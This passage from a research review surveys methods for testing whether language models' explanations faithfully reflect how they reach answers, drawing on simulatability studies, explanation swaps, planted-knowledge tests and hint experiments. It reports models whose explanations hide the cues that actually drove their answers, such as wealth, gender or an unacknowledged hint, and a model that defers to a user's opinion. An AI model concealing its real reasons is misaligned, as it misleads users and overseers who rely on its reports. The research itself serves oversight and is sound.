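Here *x* is the original question, *x′* is a version in which concept *C* has a different value, and the sum runs over the *n* such versions. P(*Y* | *x*) is the probability distribution over the model's possible answers to *x*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The other number, the explanation-implied effect, is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered, averaged over the original question and the changed versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between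 the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. It runs from 1, when the explanations most often cite the concepts with the largest effects, to −1, when they most often cite the concepts with the smallest effects.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that what the men were doing was ambiguous. But the men's tasks had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, while their wealth, which its explanations never mentioned, had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model frequently chose the man asking for help. Its faithfulness score on this question was −0.34, although the 90% interval was wide (−0.92 to 0.28) because the question involved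 so few concepts.

Matton and colleagues consider learning how explanations mislead at least as important as learning how often they do. A single score would not have revealed that the mention of wealth made the model cautious. A hospital could use the nurse result to avoid comparing applicants of different genders with the model, without knowing anything about the model's internal states.

But the definition concerns which cues influenced the choice, not the steps the model took. Suppose a model uses strategy B to choose an apartment with only a station over one with a balcony and pets. Changing the balcony or pets of either apartment never alters the choice, so only the station has a causal effect. If the model falsely says that it stopped at the station, it scores 1 because it names the only cue that had an effect. If it truthfully says that it compared 4 points with 2+1, it cites all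 three cues equally often, and the formula gives no score because a correlation is undefined when one of the two sets of numbers doesn't vary.

The measurements also depend on a second language model to list the concepts, rewrite the questions and decide what each explanation implies. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Transparent Reasoning* that these judgments can be inconsistent. They still chose this measure over tests that insert or delete single words, because doctors and other users think in terms of symptoms and demographics.

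### Helping an observer predict

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by how much it improves an observer's predictions of the model's behavior on related inputs. Hong and Roth describe such predictability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. They use it mainly to measure how useful explanations are.

Mayne and colleagues chose a measurable standard because the true explanation, which would be the ideal thing to check against, can't be observed in practice. They also argue that people value explanations mainly for showing how a model will treat similar cases. Some earlier tests planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the explanation admitted to using it. Those tests become less informative as better models stop falling for the hints, but any model should respond to changes that matter, so there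 are still responses to predict.

An unfaithful explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers. For example, "I stopped at the station" lets an observer predict the choices of a model that actually adds up points. A faithful explanation may also fail to help, if the observer can already predict the answers. Anyone with a calculator can do this for an accurate model's sums.

Some explanations, however, are only about behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) considers a model that, when asked how it handles requests involving discrimination, says it will not respond to them. The paper defines faithful self-explanation as consistency between what a model says about its behavior in one context and what it does in another. This definition suits the model's claim well, since we can check the claim by seeing whether the model refuses. "I carried the 1" makes a further claim about how the model got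 its answer.

### Self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of models' written explanations measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency is whether a model's explanations and answers fit together. An answer and an explanation could agree even if different parts of the model produced them. A model that passes a test might still contradict itself after the next change to the input. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, and a test of the model's inner workings to a lie detector, which picks up signs that are harder to suppress.

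They ran eight existing tests on 11 openly available models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results often conflicted. On one task, judging how two sentences are logically related, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on some tests and 0% on others because it gave the same answer whatever the researchers changed. An unchanged answer passes a test that rewords the chain of thought but fails one that cuts it short.

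These conflicts show that the tests don't all measure the same thing, but one of them could still measure faithfulness. A stronger reason to doubt that any of them does is that they only compare the model's outputs with one another, without examining how the model produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank call even their own measure a measure of self-consistency, although it gets closer to the model's workings by comparing how much each piece of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

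They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) also warns that a model can give a self-consistent explanation and still may have reached its answer another way. The paper measures self-consistency anyway, because it gives information about a model's behavior and the method works on any model. Whether self-consistency is even necessary depends on how much the explanation covers. If a model adds up points for some pairs of apartments and stops at the first difference for others, a true explanation of one choice may not describe the next.

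### Choosing a definition

Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. The table compares what each definition would accept as faithful. It includes self-consistency because many tests measure it, although Parcalabescu and Frank do not offer it as a definition of faithfulness.

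| Standard | What it asks for | Evidence that meets it | Can a false account of the steps pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process faithfulness, the idea Jacovi and Goldberg start from | A correct description of the procedure | Evidence about the steps; no agreed test | No, by definition |
| Behavioral faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term | The same outputs as the model | Matching answers | Yes |
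| Explanatory faithfulness, from Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The same intermediate states as the model | Matching activations at each layer | Only if the error is too fine for the match to detect |
| Causal concept faithfulness, from Matton and colleagues | Citing concepts in line with their effect on the answer | Answers to edited questions, compared with what the explanations cite | Yes, if it cites the right concepts |
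| Predictive value, from Mayne and colleagues | Helping an observer predict answers to related inputs | Better predictions with the explanation than without it | Yes, if it leads to the right predictions |
| Self-consistency, as Parcalabescu and Frank describe it | Agreement between a model's explanations and its answers | Outputs that fit together when the input or the written reasoning changes | Yes |

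A false explanation can pass tests based only on a model's answers, but these tests don't require access to the model's internal states. Someone who can only send questions to a commercial model may have no other way to test its explanations, and such tests can still expose a hiring model that hides its use of gender.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the right test of an explanation depends on what people use it to claim. They study explanations that score or select parts of the input. Suppose a model rates the review "wonderful film, superb acting" as positive, and the explanation highlights "wonderful". This could mean that the word is enough for a positive rating, which a tester can check by deleting everything else. It could also mean that the rating depends on the word, which a tester can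 check by deleting only "wonderful". If either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough by itself, the explanation passes the first check and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues show that two established measures based on these checks can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

How an explanation will be used can sometimes determine which claim matters. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must give its principal reasons. According to the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues cite, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that correctly cites low income can therefore meet the requirement without describing any steps in the decision.

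Shanklin and colleagues compare tests that all judge an explanation by how the model scores different inputs. They treat whether an explanation must instead match the model's internal computation as a deeper disagreement about which facts count as evidence of faithfulness. A stated strategy such as carrying in addition raises this question because it describes the steps of a computation.

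## How well do models' explanations predict their behavior?

A model's explanation of one answer usually helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Researchers call this simulatability. Some treat it as a definition of faithfulness, but anyone can measure it without accepting that definition. The size of the benefit varies widely with the observer and the questions, and much of it doesn't depend on the model having written the explanation.

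### A test on 18 models

Mayne and colleagues measured simulatability in 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 that were current in early 2026. They took their items, each with two possible answers, from seven public datasets. Six contain records about people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may quit. The seventh contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups.

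For each record, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, and used it as the counterfactual item. They used real records to avoid impossible combinations of features. When they tried the method of Matton and colleagues, which changes one concept at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. For the dilemmas, they instead made pairs by changing how many of each kind of person were in danger. They had 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

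Five language models acted as predictors. Each received the original item, the tested model's answer to it, and the counterfactual item, and made predictions with and without the explanation.

The simplest measure of an explanation's value is the increase in the predictors' accuracy. But five points mean more to a predictor who is already right 90% of the time, and so loses half its errors, than to one who is right 50% of the time and loses a tenth. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the increase by the most that accuracy could have increased, and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

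NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Here *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is their accuracy with it. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they did not change accuracy, and a negative gain means that they lowered it. For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, or a gain of 34.7%.

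All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. Beyond a modest size, larger models didn't reliably give better explanations. The gain varied more between datasets than between models. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, meaning that its explanations made predictions of its moral choices less accurate.

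Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. To see how many, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor who always names the model's most common answer. For Gemma 3 27B, the ideal gain was 91.0% and the actual gain was 34.9%. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal gain was 77.8% and the actual gain was 35.6%. So most of the predictors' errors involved regular behavior that the explanations didn't convey.

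Some of the gain may also have little to do with how the model decides. Without the explanation, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases where the model's answer stayed the same on the counterfactual item, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, they did so in 12% to 20%. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations correct a bias in the predictors. But almost any argument for the original answer might make a predictor more likely to expect that answer again.

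### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the counterfactual item wrong after reading it. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, and between 6% and 9% for most of the larger models. These rates include items that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

In one car dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers switched the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men, even though the same principle meant going straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this pair of dilemmas.

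A prediction test works well here because the stated principle gives a definite answer to the second dilemma. The model gave the other answer. A different strategy, sparing the women, fits both of the model's answers, but two answers are too few to show that the model used it.

The wider pattern doesn't look like concealment of a bias, although the example does. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the counterfactual item changed a person's education, but not when it changed their race, sex or age. In the cancer dataset, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised the rate most, by a factor of 1.83. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble explaining how they used the features that mattered to the task. That conclusion describes an average over these datasets, so a model could still hide its use of gender in a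 particular kind of decision, as GPT-3.5 did when choosing between nurses.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation might help predict a model's behavior because it reports something about the model, or because any sensible case for the answer would help. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. That outside model was explaining its own answer, not the first model's. The researchers used the top three models in each family and left out any predictor related to the model that wrote the explanation.

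| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation | Difference in points | Outsider's gain as a share of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

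Mayne and colleagues emphasize the fourth column. A model's own explanation was better than the outsider's in all five families, by more than chance would explain, even when the outsider was a stronger model. They infer that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks if it sees only their questions and answers. One possible source is the private reasoning that many of these models write before they answer. But the Gemma models write none and still had an advantage, which the researchers count as evidence of introspection.

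In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed low salary, junior position, age and education. In the counterfactual item, the employee was better educated and had stayed longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they had read the explanation from the model they were predicting, and wrong when they had read the other model's.

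The last column matters more for judging stated strategies. Explanations from another model produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, although that model had no access to the workings of the one being predicted and wasn't writing about it. A gain of about 30% is therefore weak evidence that a model has reported its own procedure, because an explanation that could not be such a report would produce most of the same gain.

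The swap shows that most of the gain doesn't require self-knowledge. It doesn't show that only a tenth of a model's explanation comes from self-knowledge, because a model might know its own reasons and still write only what an outsider would have guessed. Similarly, a person who took an umbrella can explain why by remembering the reason, and someone else can give the same true explanation by looking at the sky.

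The share also varies with the models. When the researchers swapped explanations only between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at four levels of reasoning effort, the advantage of a model's own explanation ranged from 3.4 to 8.9 points. It was largest for GPT-5.2 with no reasoning, where Claude's explanations supplied only 72% of the gain. The advantage is therefore real in these data, and sometimes substantial.

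### Knowing one's tendencies and knowing one's procedure

A person may know that they always end up in the window seat without knowing how they decide. That kind of knowledge is enough to win in the swap experiment.

Suppose two models choose apartments by adding up points. The first gives 4 points for a nearby station, 2 for a balcony and 1 for allowing pets. The second gives 4 for a balcony, 2 for a nearby station and 1 for allowing pets. Each model's explanation, which is false, is that it compares the apartments on its most important feature and stops there if they differ. If one apartment has a nearby station and a balcony and the other has neither, both models choose the apartment that has them. The first model's explanation attributes this choice to the station, and the second's to the balcony.

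The counterfactual item is a choice between an apartment with only a station and one with only a balcony. The first model picks the station, by 4 points to 2. Its own explanation predicts this choice, and the second model's explanation predicts the opposite. As in the experiment, the model's own explanation therefore predicts its choice better than the outsider's does. It is right about which cue the model favors, although it is false about the steps.

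The opposite result is also possible. Suppose one model uses strategy A, which stops at the first difference, and another uses strategy B, which adds up points, and both put the station first. If we swap the models' explanations of their own procedures, the predictors do just as well, because the two strategies choose the same apartment in all 28 pairs. By the standard of the swap experiment, neither model has privileged self-knowledge, even if both explanations are completely accurate.

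The advantage in the experiment thus measures whether an explanation conveys what is distinctive about a model's answers. A model could convey that without examining its own workings. If training has led it to treat a short time in a job as a sign that someone will leave, the same training may lead it to mention that when asked for reasons. Some explanations may also have shaped the answers. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, and when the explanation came first, it was part of the input for the answer.

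If the advantage is knowledge of tendencies, an outsider should be able to catch up by studying the model's behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested something close to this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Each test item is a claim that a particular edit to a prompt would change what a model does. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". So the claim that renaming them would change the model's behavior is true.

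Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about a model's behavior. Each learned from 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, from the same number about the other model. On new claims, a model trained on its own behavior did no better than the other model trained on that same behavior. The researchers therefore found no evidence of privileged access, which would give a model an advantage in judging claims about itself.

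This result is compatible with the swap experiment. The outsiders in the swap had learned nothing about the model they stood in for, while the outsiders here had thousands of examples. A model's advantage in knowing its own tendencies could disappear once an outsider has studied them. But the comparison is loose, because the models here are smaller and gave yes-or-no predictions rather than explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found an advantage for the same two models on questions with planted hints. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may appear on more varied items only after more training.

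### Different observers and different items

The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' test were all language models, and explanations helped the better predictors less. The two strongest were right on about 78% and 79% of items without an explanation and gained about 5 points with one. The other three started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 or 12 points. An observer who already understands how such models tend to answer has less to learn from an explanation.

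Hong and Roth found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The 28 people in their study improved only from 61.4% to 63.4% at predicting GPT-4's answers, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

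The scoring probably accounts for part of the gap between people and judge models. People had to guess every time, while judge models could decline if they thought the answer couldn't be inferred. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no items, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that declining was scored as a wrong answer. If so, an explanation could raise a judge's score just by leading it to decline less often.

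The participants' notes show how an explanation can raise confidence without improving predictions. One participant first made a correct prediction without an explanation. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the participant inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and this new prediction was wrong. Hong and Roth state that they do not claim the explanations are faithful.

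A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about short passages, and a judge model predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The share of exactly correct predictions rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when the judge read the model's chain of thought, but by only about 3 to 4.5 points when it read an explanation the model gave after answering.

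The researchers built a third kind of explanation from experiments rather than from the model's own account. They altered parts of the passage, watched how the output changed, and put the most influential sentence into a fixed template that began by saying what the model mainly relied on. These explanations added 10 to 17 points, three to five times as much as the explanations the model gave after the fact. When another language model rewrote the same evidence more fluently, the benefit shrank to about 2 points.

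Hong and Roth also ran a version of the swap. Llama-3-8B's chain of thought improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much. They conclude that a chain of thought helps mainly by giving information about the task, and only secondarily about the model.

The studies disagree on whether a chain of thought predicts a model's behavior better than a short explanation does. The chain of thought was much better on the passages. The two were about equal on the general-knowledge questions, and the short explanation was better for the Qwen 3 models in Mayne and colleagues' test. Differences between the test items probably explain much of the disagreement. Reasoning about a passage can include facts that also answer the next question about it. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning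 that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the judge then correctly predicted that the model would give no founding date for the latter. A patient's record offers fewer such facts, and the predictor mostly needs to know which features matter. A short explanation lists those features in about 135 words on average, compared with 722 for the full reasoning.

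The 24 points from one study and the 3 from another depend on how much information an explanation gives about the next item and how much the observer could have worked out without it, so they don't measure how well models know themselves.

### Training explanations to predict

Since predictiveness is measurable, developers can train for it. Hase and Potts (2026) did this for chains of thought in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning on one item and predicts the first model's answer to a counterfactual item. Training reinforces reasoning that leads to a correct prediction and discourages reasoning that does not. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.

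The experiment used two kinds of item. In the first, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one answer, and the counterfactual question omits it. The simulator has to work out whether the cue decided the answer. Training improved gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points across four datasets, on a score that combines catching the answers that depended on the cue with recognizing those that did not. On logic problems, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

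The second kind of item was more general. Another model wrote related questions, for instance asking for the least of something instead of the most. On these questions, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, predictions made without the reasoning improved too, so the improvement there came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Training on one kind of item did not help with the other, and training on cues that favored an answer helped little with cues that argued against one.

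In an example from Hase and Potts, a user said they had eaten their husband's last donut, asked whether this was unacceptable, and added that they thought it was not. Before training, the model agreed. Its reasoning noted the user's opinion but gave only moral grounds for the answer. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Its final answer was the same, but a reader could now tell what it would have said without the user's opinion.

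This is a clear improvement for anyone monitoring a model, but it is less clear what it shows about the model's procedure. The rewritten reasoning mentions the cue because removing the cue had changed the model's answer. So the text the model learned to imitate was based on its behavior, not on an examination of how the cue affected it. Since the reasoning comes before the answer, training may also have changed the procedure, so that the model now works out its own view and then defers to the cue. Or the model may have learned to add a true sentence about the cue while reaching its answer as it did before. The simulator would give the same score in either case.

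Karvonen and colleagues trained models on less constrained explanations. Their system ran a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flagged behavior that seemed surprising. An agent then tested 5 to 15 edits to find the cause. The researchers trained models to give the resulting explanations when asked why they had behaved that way. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones. The explanations included confident claims that specific edits would change the behavior, and these claims were often wrong.

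Explanations drawn from a model's internal activations did not mislead a strong predictor in this way, but they didn't help it either. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked true claims about Gemma 3 27B above false ones 81.4% of the time when given only the transcript, and about 81% of the time with any of three tools for reading Gemma's activations.

These results look much worse than those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations helped all five predictors, but the items are again very different. A patient's record has about a dozen features, and a predictor can guess which ones a doctor would care about. Karvonen and colleagues selected behavior because it was unexpected, and its causes were often details such as the name of a parameter. Their false claims were also plausible, since each named a cause that the investigating agent had thought worth testing. A reasonable-sounding explanation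 therefore helps with the patient records but can mislead predictors about unexpected behavior. It would be unwise to expect a 30% gain on the surprising behavior that people most want explained.

### Models with planted knowledge

None of these experiments can check the gain against the procedure the model actually used. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to solve this problem by planting the reasons for a model's answers. They made two versions of a model, usually by putting false information in its prompt. For example, one version is given the information that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is therefore faithful only to the first version.

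Another of their tasks comes closer to showing a difference in steps. The model has to count the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. One version has normal knowledge and answers 2 by counting the grape and the kiwifruit. The other has learned that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, so it also answers 2, but by counting the countertop and the kiwifruit.

The researchers tested seven measures of faithfulness on a pair of explanations for each question, one true of the version being tested and one true only of the other version. A measure succeeded if it scored the true explanation higher, which random choice would do half the time. Simulatability succeeded on between 0.5% and 7.7% of pairs, depending on the model and task.

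Simulatability could hardly ever distinguish the two explanations, and these figures are much more likely to reflect ties than consistently higher scores for the false explanation. Zaman and Srivastava measured whether an explanation helped a simulator predict the answer to the same question it explained. On a single question, this score can only be 1, 0 or −1. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" both point to the answer no, so they will usually get the same score, and the researchers counted a tie as a failure. Consistent with this, success rates rose sharply when they replaced pass-or-fail versions of other measures with graded ones, in one case from 0.8% to 82.4%.

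None of the seven measures beat chance on every task with both models. A model should also assign a higher probability to an explanation that matches its planted knowledge than to one that doesn't, but on a task about capital cities it did so less than half the time. The edits for that task may not have worked, in which case the explanation treated as faithful was not faithful.

This study therefore doesn't show whether the gain that Mayne and colleagues measure would be larger for explanations known to be true than for those known to be false, because they ask for predictions about a different item from the one explained. A different item can separate a true explanation from a false one. If the simulator had to predict the answer to "Is Rihanna a researcher?", the two explanations would lead to opposite predictions, and only the true explanation would lead to the right one. Asking whether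 a grape is a fruit would likewise separate the two ways of counting to 2, but no choice between apartments would separate strategies A and B.

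## Which test items can tell two strategies apart?

An item helps decide between two strategies only if they predict different observations for it. Researchers can call such an item discriminating. Adding items that aren't discriminating makes a test longer without making it more informative about which strategy was used.

### Working out the predictions first

A tester can look for discriminating items before running the model by listing the strategies the model might be using, working out each strategy's answer to every candidate item, and keeping the items on which the answers differ.

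The stated strategy of the model that chooses between apartments is to check the station, then the balcony, then pets, and stop at the first cue on which the apartments differ. If the model really adds 4, 2 and 1 points for these cues, it makes the same choice as the stated strategy on every pair, so no test item can tell the two apart. If it adds 5, 4 and 3 points instead, the strategies disagree on exactly one of the 28 pairs, where one apartment has only the station and the other has only the balcony and pets. The stated strategy picks the apartment with the station, while adding points favors the other, by 7 to 5. In every other pair where only one apartment has the station, that apartment also has the higher total. When the apartments tie on the station, the strategies still agree because the balcony's 4 points beat the 3 for pets.

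A tester who picks pairs at random can easily miss the one pair that tells the two strategies apart. Each draw has a 27/28 chance of being some other pair, so 20 random draws, with repeats allowed, have a (27/28)²⁰ chance, or about 48%, of leaving it out. The false explanation would then match every answer. Getting a 95% chance of including the pair would take 83 draws. Even a tester who posed all 28 pairs would find 96% agreement and might dismiss the one mismatch as a slip. A tester who had worked out the predictions would pose that one pair many times, changing the wording and the order of the apartments.

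One item is rarely enough to tell more than two strategies apart. The table adds two more strategies, counting each apartment's advantages equally and considering only the station.

| Choice | Stop at first difference | Add 5, 4 and 3 | Count advantages | Station only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station against balcony and pets | Station | Balcony and pets | Balcony and pets | Station |
| Station against balcony | Station | Station | Tie | Station |
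| Balcony against pets | Balcony | Balcony | Tie | Tie |
| Station and pets against balcony | Station and pets | Station and pets | Station and pets | Station and pets |

The choice in the bottom row can't separate the strategies, because all four give the same answer. The other choices work best in sequence. If the model prefers the station to a balcony and pets, it may be stopping at the first difference or looking only at the station, and the choice between a balcony and pets will separate those two. If it prefers the balcony and pets, it may be adding points or counting advantages, and the choice between the station and a balcony will separate those. When a strategy produces a tie, the model has to guess or fall back on some habit, such as taking the first apartment listed, so the tester needs to repeat the choice in both orders.

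Engineers who test circuits and communications software use the same idea. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis call an input a separating sequence if it makes a machine give different outputs depending on which of two internal states it started in. They also describe adaptive tests, in which the tester chooses each input based on the outputs so far.

The apartment example works because the list of rival strategies happened to include the one the model used. If the model had used a strategy the tester had not thought of, the test could have ruled out all but one of the listed strategies, leaving one that was also wrong.

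### Problems that set weight against distance

Psychologists have used discriminating items for decades to study how children reason. In a well-known task, a child sees a balance scale with evenly spaced pegs on each arm. Blocks hold the scale level while the experimenter puts weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts which side will go down when the blocks are removed. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

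The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed in 1976 that children progress through four rules:

- **Rule I:** Compare the weights and ignore distance.
- **Rule II:** Compare the weights, and use distance only if they are equal.
- **Rule III:** Consider both, but guess if one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- **Rule IV:** Multiply weight by distance.

Rule II has the same form as stopping at the first difference, with weight as the first cue. Siegler drew up the rules after interviewing children, then chose six types of problem so that a child's rule could be identified from the child's predictions alone. Schmidt and Ling (1996), in *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development*, list the percentage of correct answers that each rule should produce.

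| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance: equal weights at equal distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight: only the weights differ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance: only the distances differ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, and the heavier side goes down | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, and the more distant side goes down | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
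| Conflict, and the scale balances | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

The figure of 33 comes from guessing among three answers. A child who has never thought about distance should get every problem in the fourth row right, while a child who has begun to take it into account should get only a third right. Children's results show this dip, and performance recovers once they learn to combine the two cues. A total score would hide this pattern, because the evidence for a rule is in which problems a child gets wrong.

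The table separates the rules it lists but not every rule a child could use. Suppose a child adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them. With three weights on the second peg against two weights on the fourth, multiplying gives 6 against 8 and adding gives 5 against 6, so both rules predict that the side with two weights will go down. On a scale with five pegs and up to five weights on each side, there are 100 conflict problems, not counting mirror images. Adding gives the right answer to 74 of them, and to every problem without a conflict. To tell adding from multiplying, a tester needs one of the other 26, such as five weights on the first peg against two on the third, where multiplying gives 5 against 6 but adding gives 6 against 5.

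People use rules that a tester might not list. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well gave balance problems to 22 university students who didn't know the correct rule, and asked them to explain each prediction. All the students realized early that both weight and distance mattered, but before they found the rule, they compared problems with earlier ones, judged distances roughly, and used numerical rules that worked only for some problems.

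A pattern of answers can also match a rule the system does not contain. Schmidt and Ling describe several small neural networks that learned the task from examples and went through the same stages as children. One, built by Shultz and colleagues, reached the level of Rule IV without any explicit rules. Schmidt and Ling's own program, which learns a branching series of checks on a problem's features, also goes through the stages in order.

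Some evidence suggests that the four rules don't fully describe how children solve these problems. In 1986, Ferretti and Butterfield found that children did better when the two products differed by more. A child could be classified as using a higher rule with one set of problems than with another, even though both sets contained the same six types. Siegler's rules don't predict this, since none of them makes a problem easier when the difference is larger. Ferretti and Butterfield found this effect by varying something the rules treat as irrelevant, and the same approach works on language models.

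### Adding a cue that should make no difference

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about biology and supports its choice with facts about cells. A tester can add a remark that favors a different option. The model will keep its answer if it relies only on those facts, but will switch if it follows the remark.

Experiments of this kind did much to make researchers doubt that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts their history. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models' answers shifted when an authority figure supposedly favored an option, or when the correct answers in the examples followed a positional pattern, although the models' reasoning never mentioned these influences. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed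 the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once with no hint and once with each of the six hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs, or about 29%. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By kind of hint, the share was 53.9% for appeals to the user's opinion and 35.5% for appeals to consistency.

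These percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Some of the gap may come from differences in what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

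Models can also credit a cue that did not change their answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) measured, for each of seven cues, how many of the switched answers credited the cue and how many of the answers that credited the cue had switched. For the cue that DeepSeek-R1 credited most often, the figures were 59.4% and 63.0%, so more than a third of the answers that credited the cue had not switched. It credited another cue in none of its switched answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to reason at length, credited each cue in at most 6.7% of switched answers.

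In a second paper on faithfulness, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Any short text has to leave out much of a large computation, and the steps it does mention may be real. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, in which at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers failed to mention the hint. They then looked for signs that those same explanations mattered.

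One check was to replace the written reasoning with an ellipsis, as Cox and colleagues did. The answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations in many of the settings, and for 60% in the best one. Another check asked how much of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Let *x* be the question without the hint, *c* the reasoning that the model writes for it, and *c*ₕ the reasoning that it writes when the hint is present. The indirect effect of the hint is

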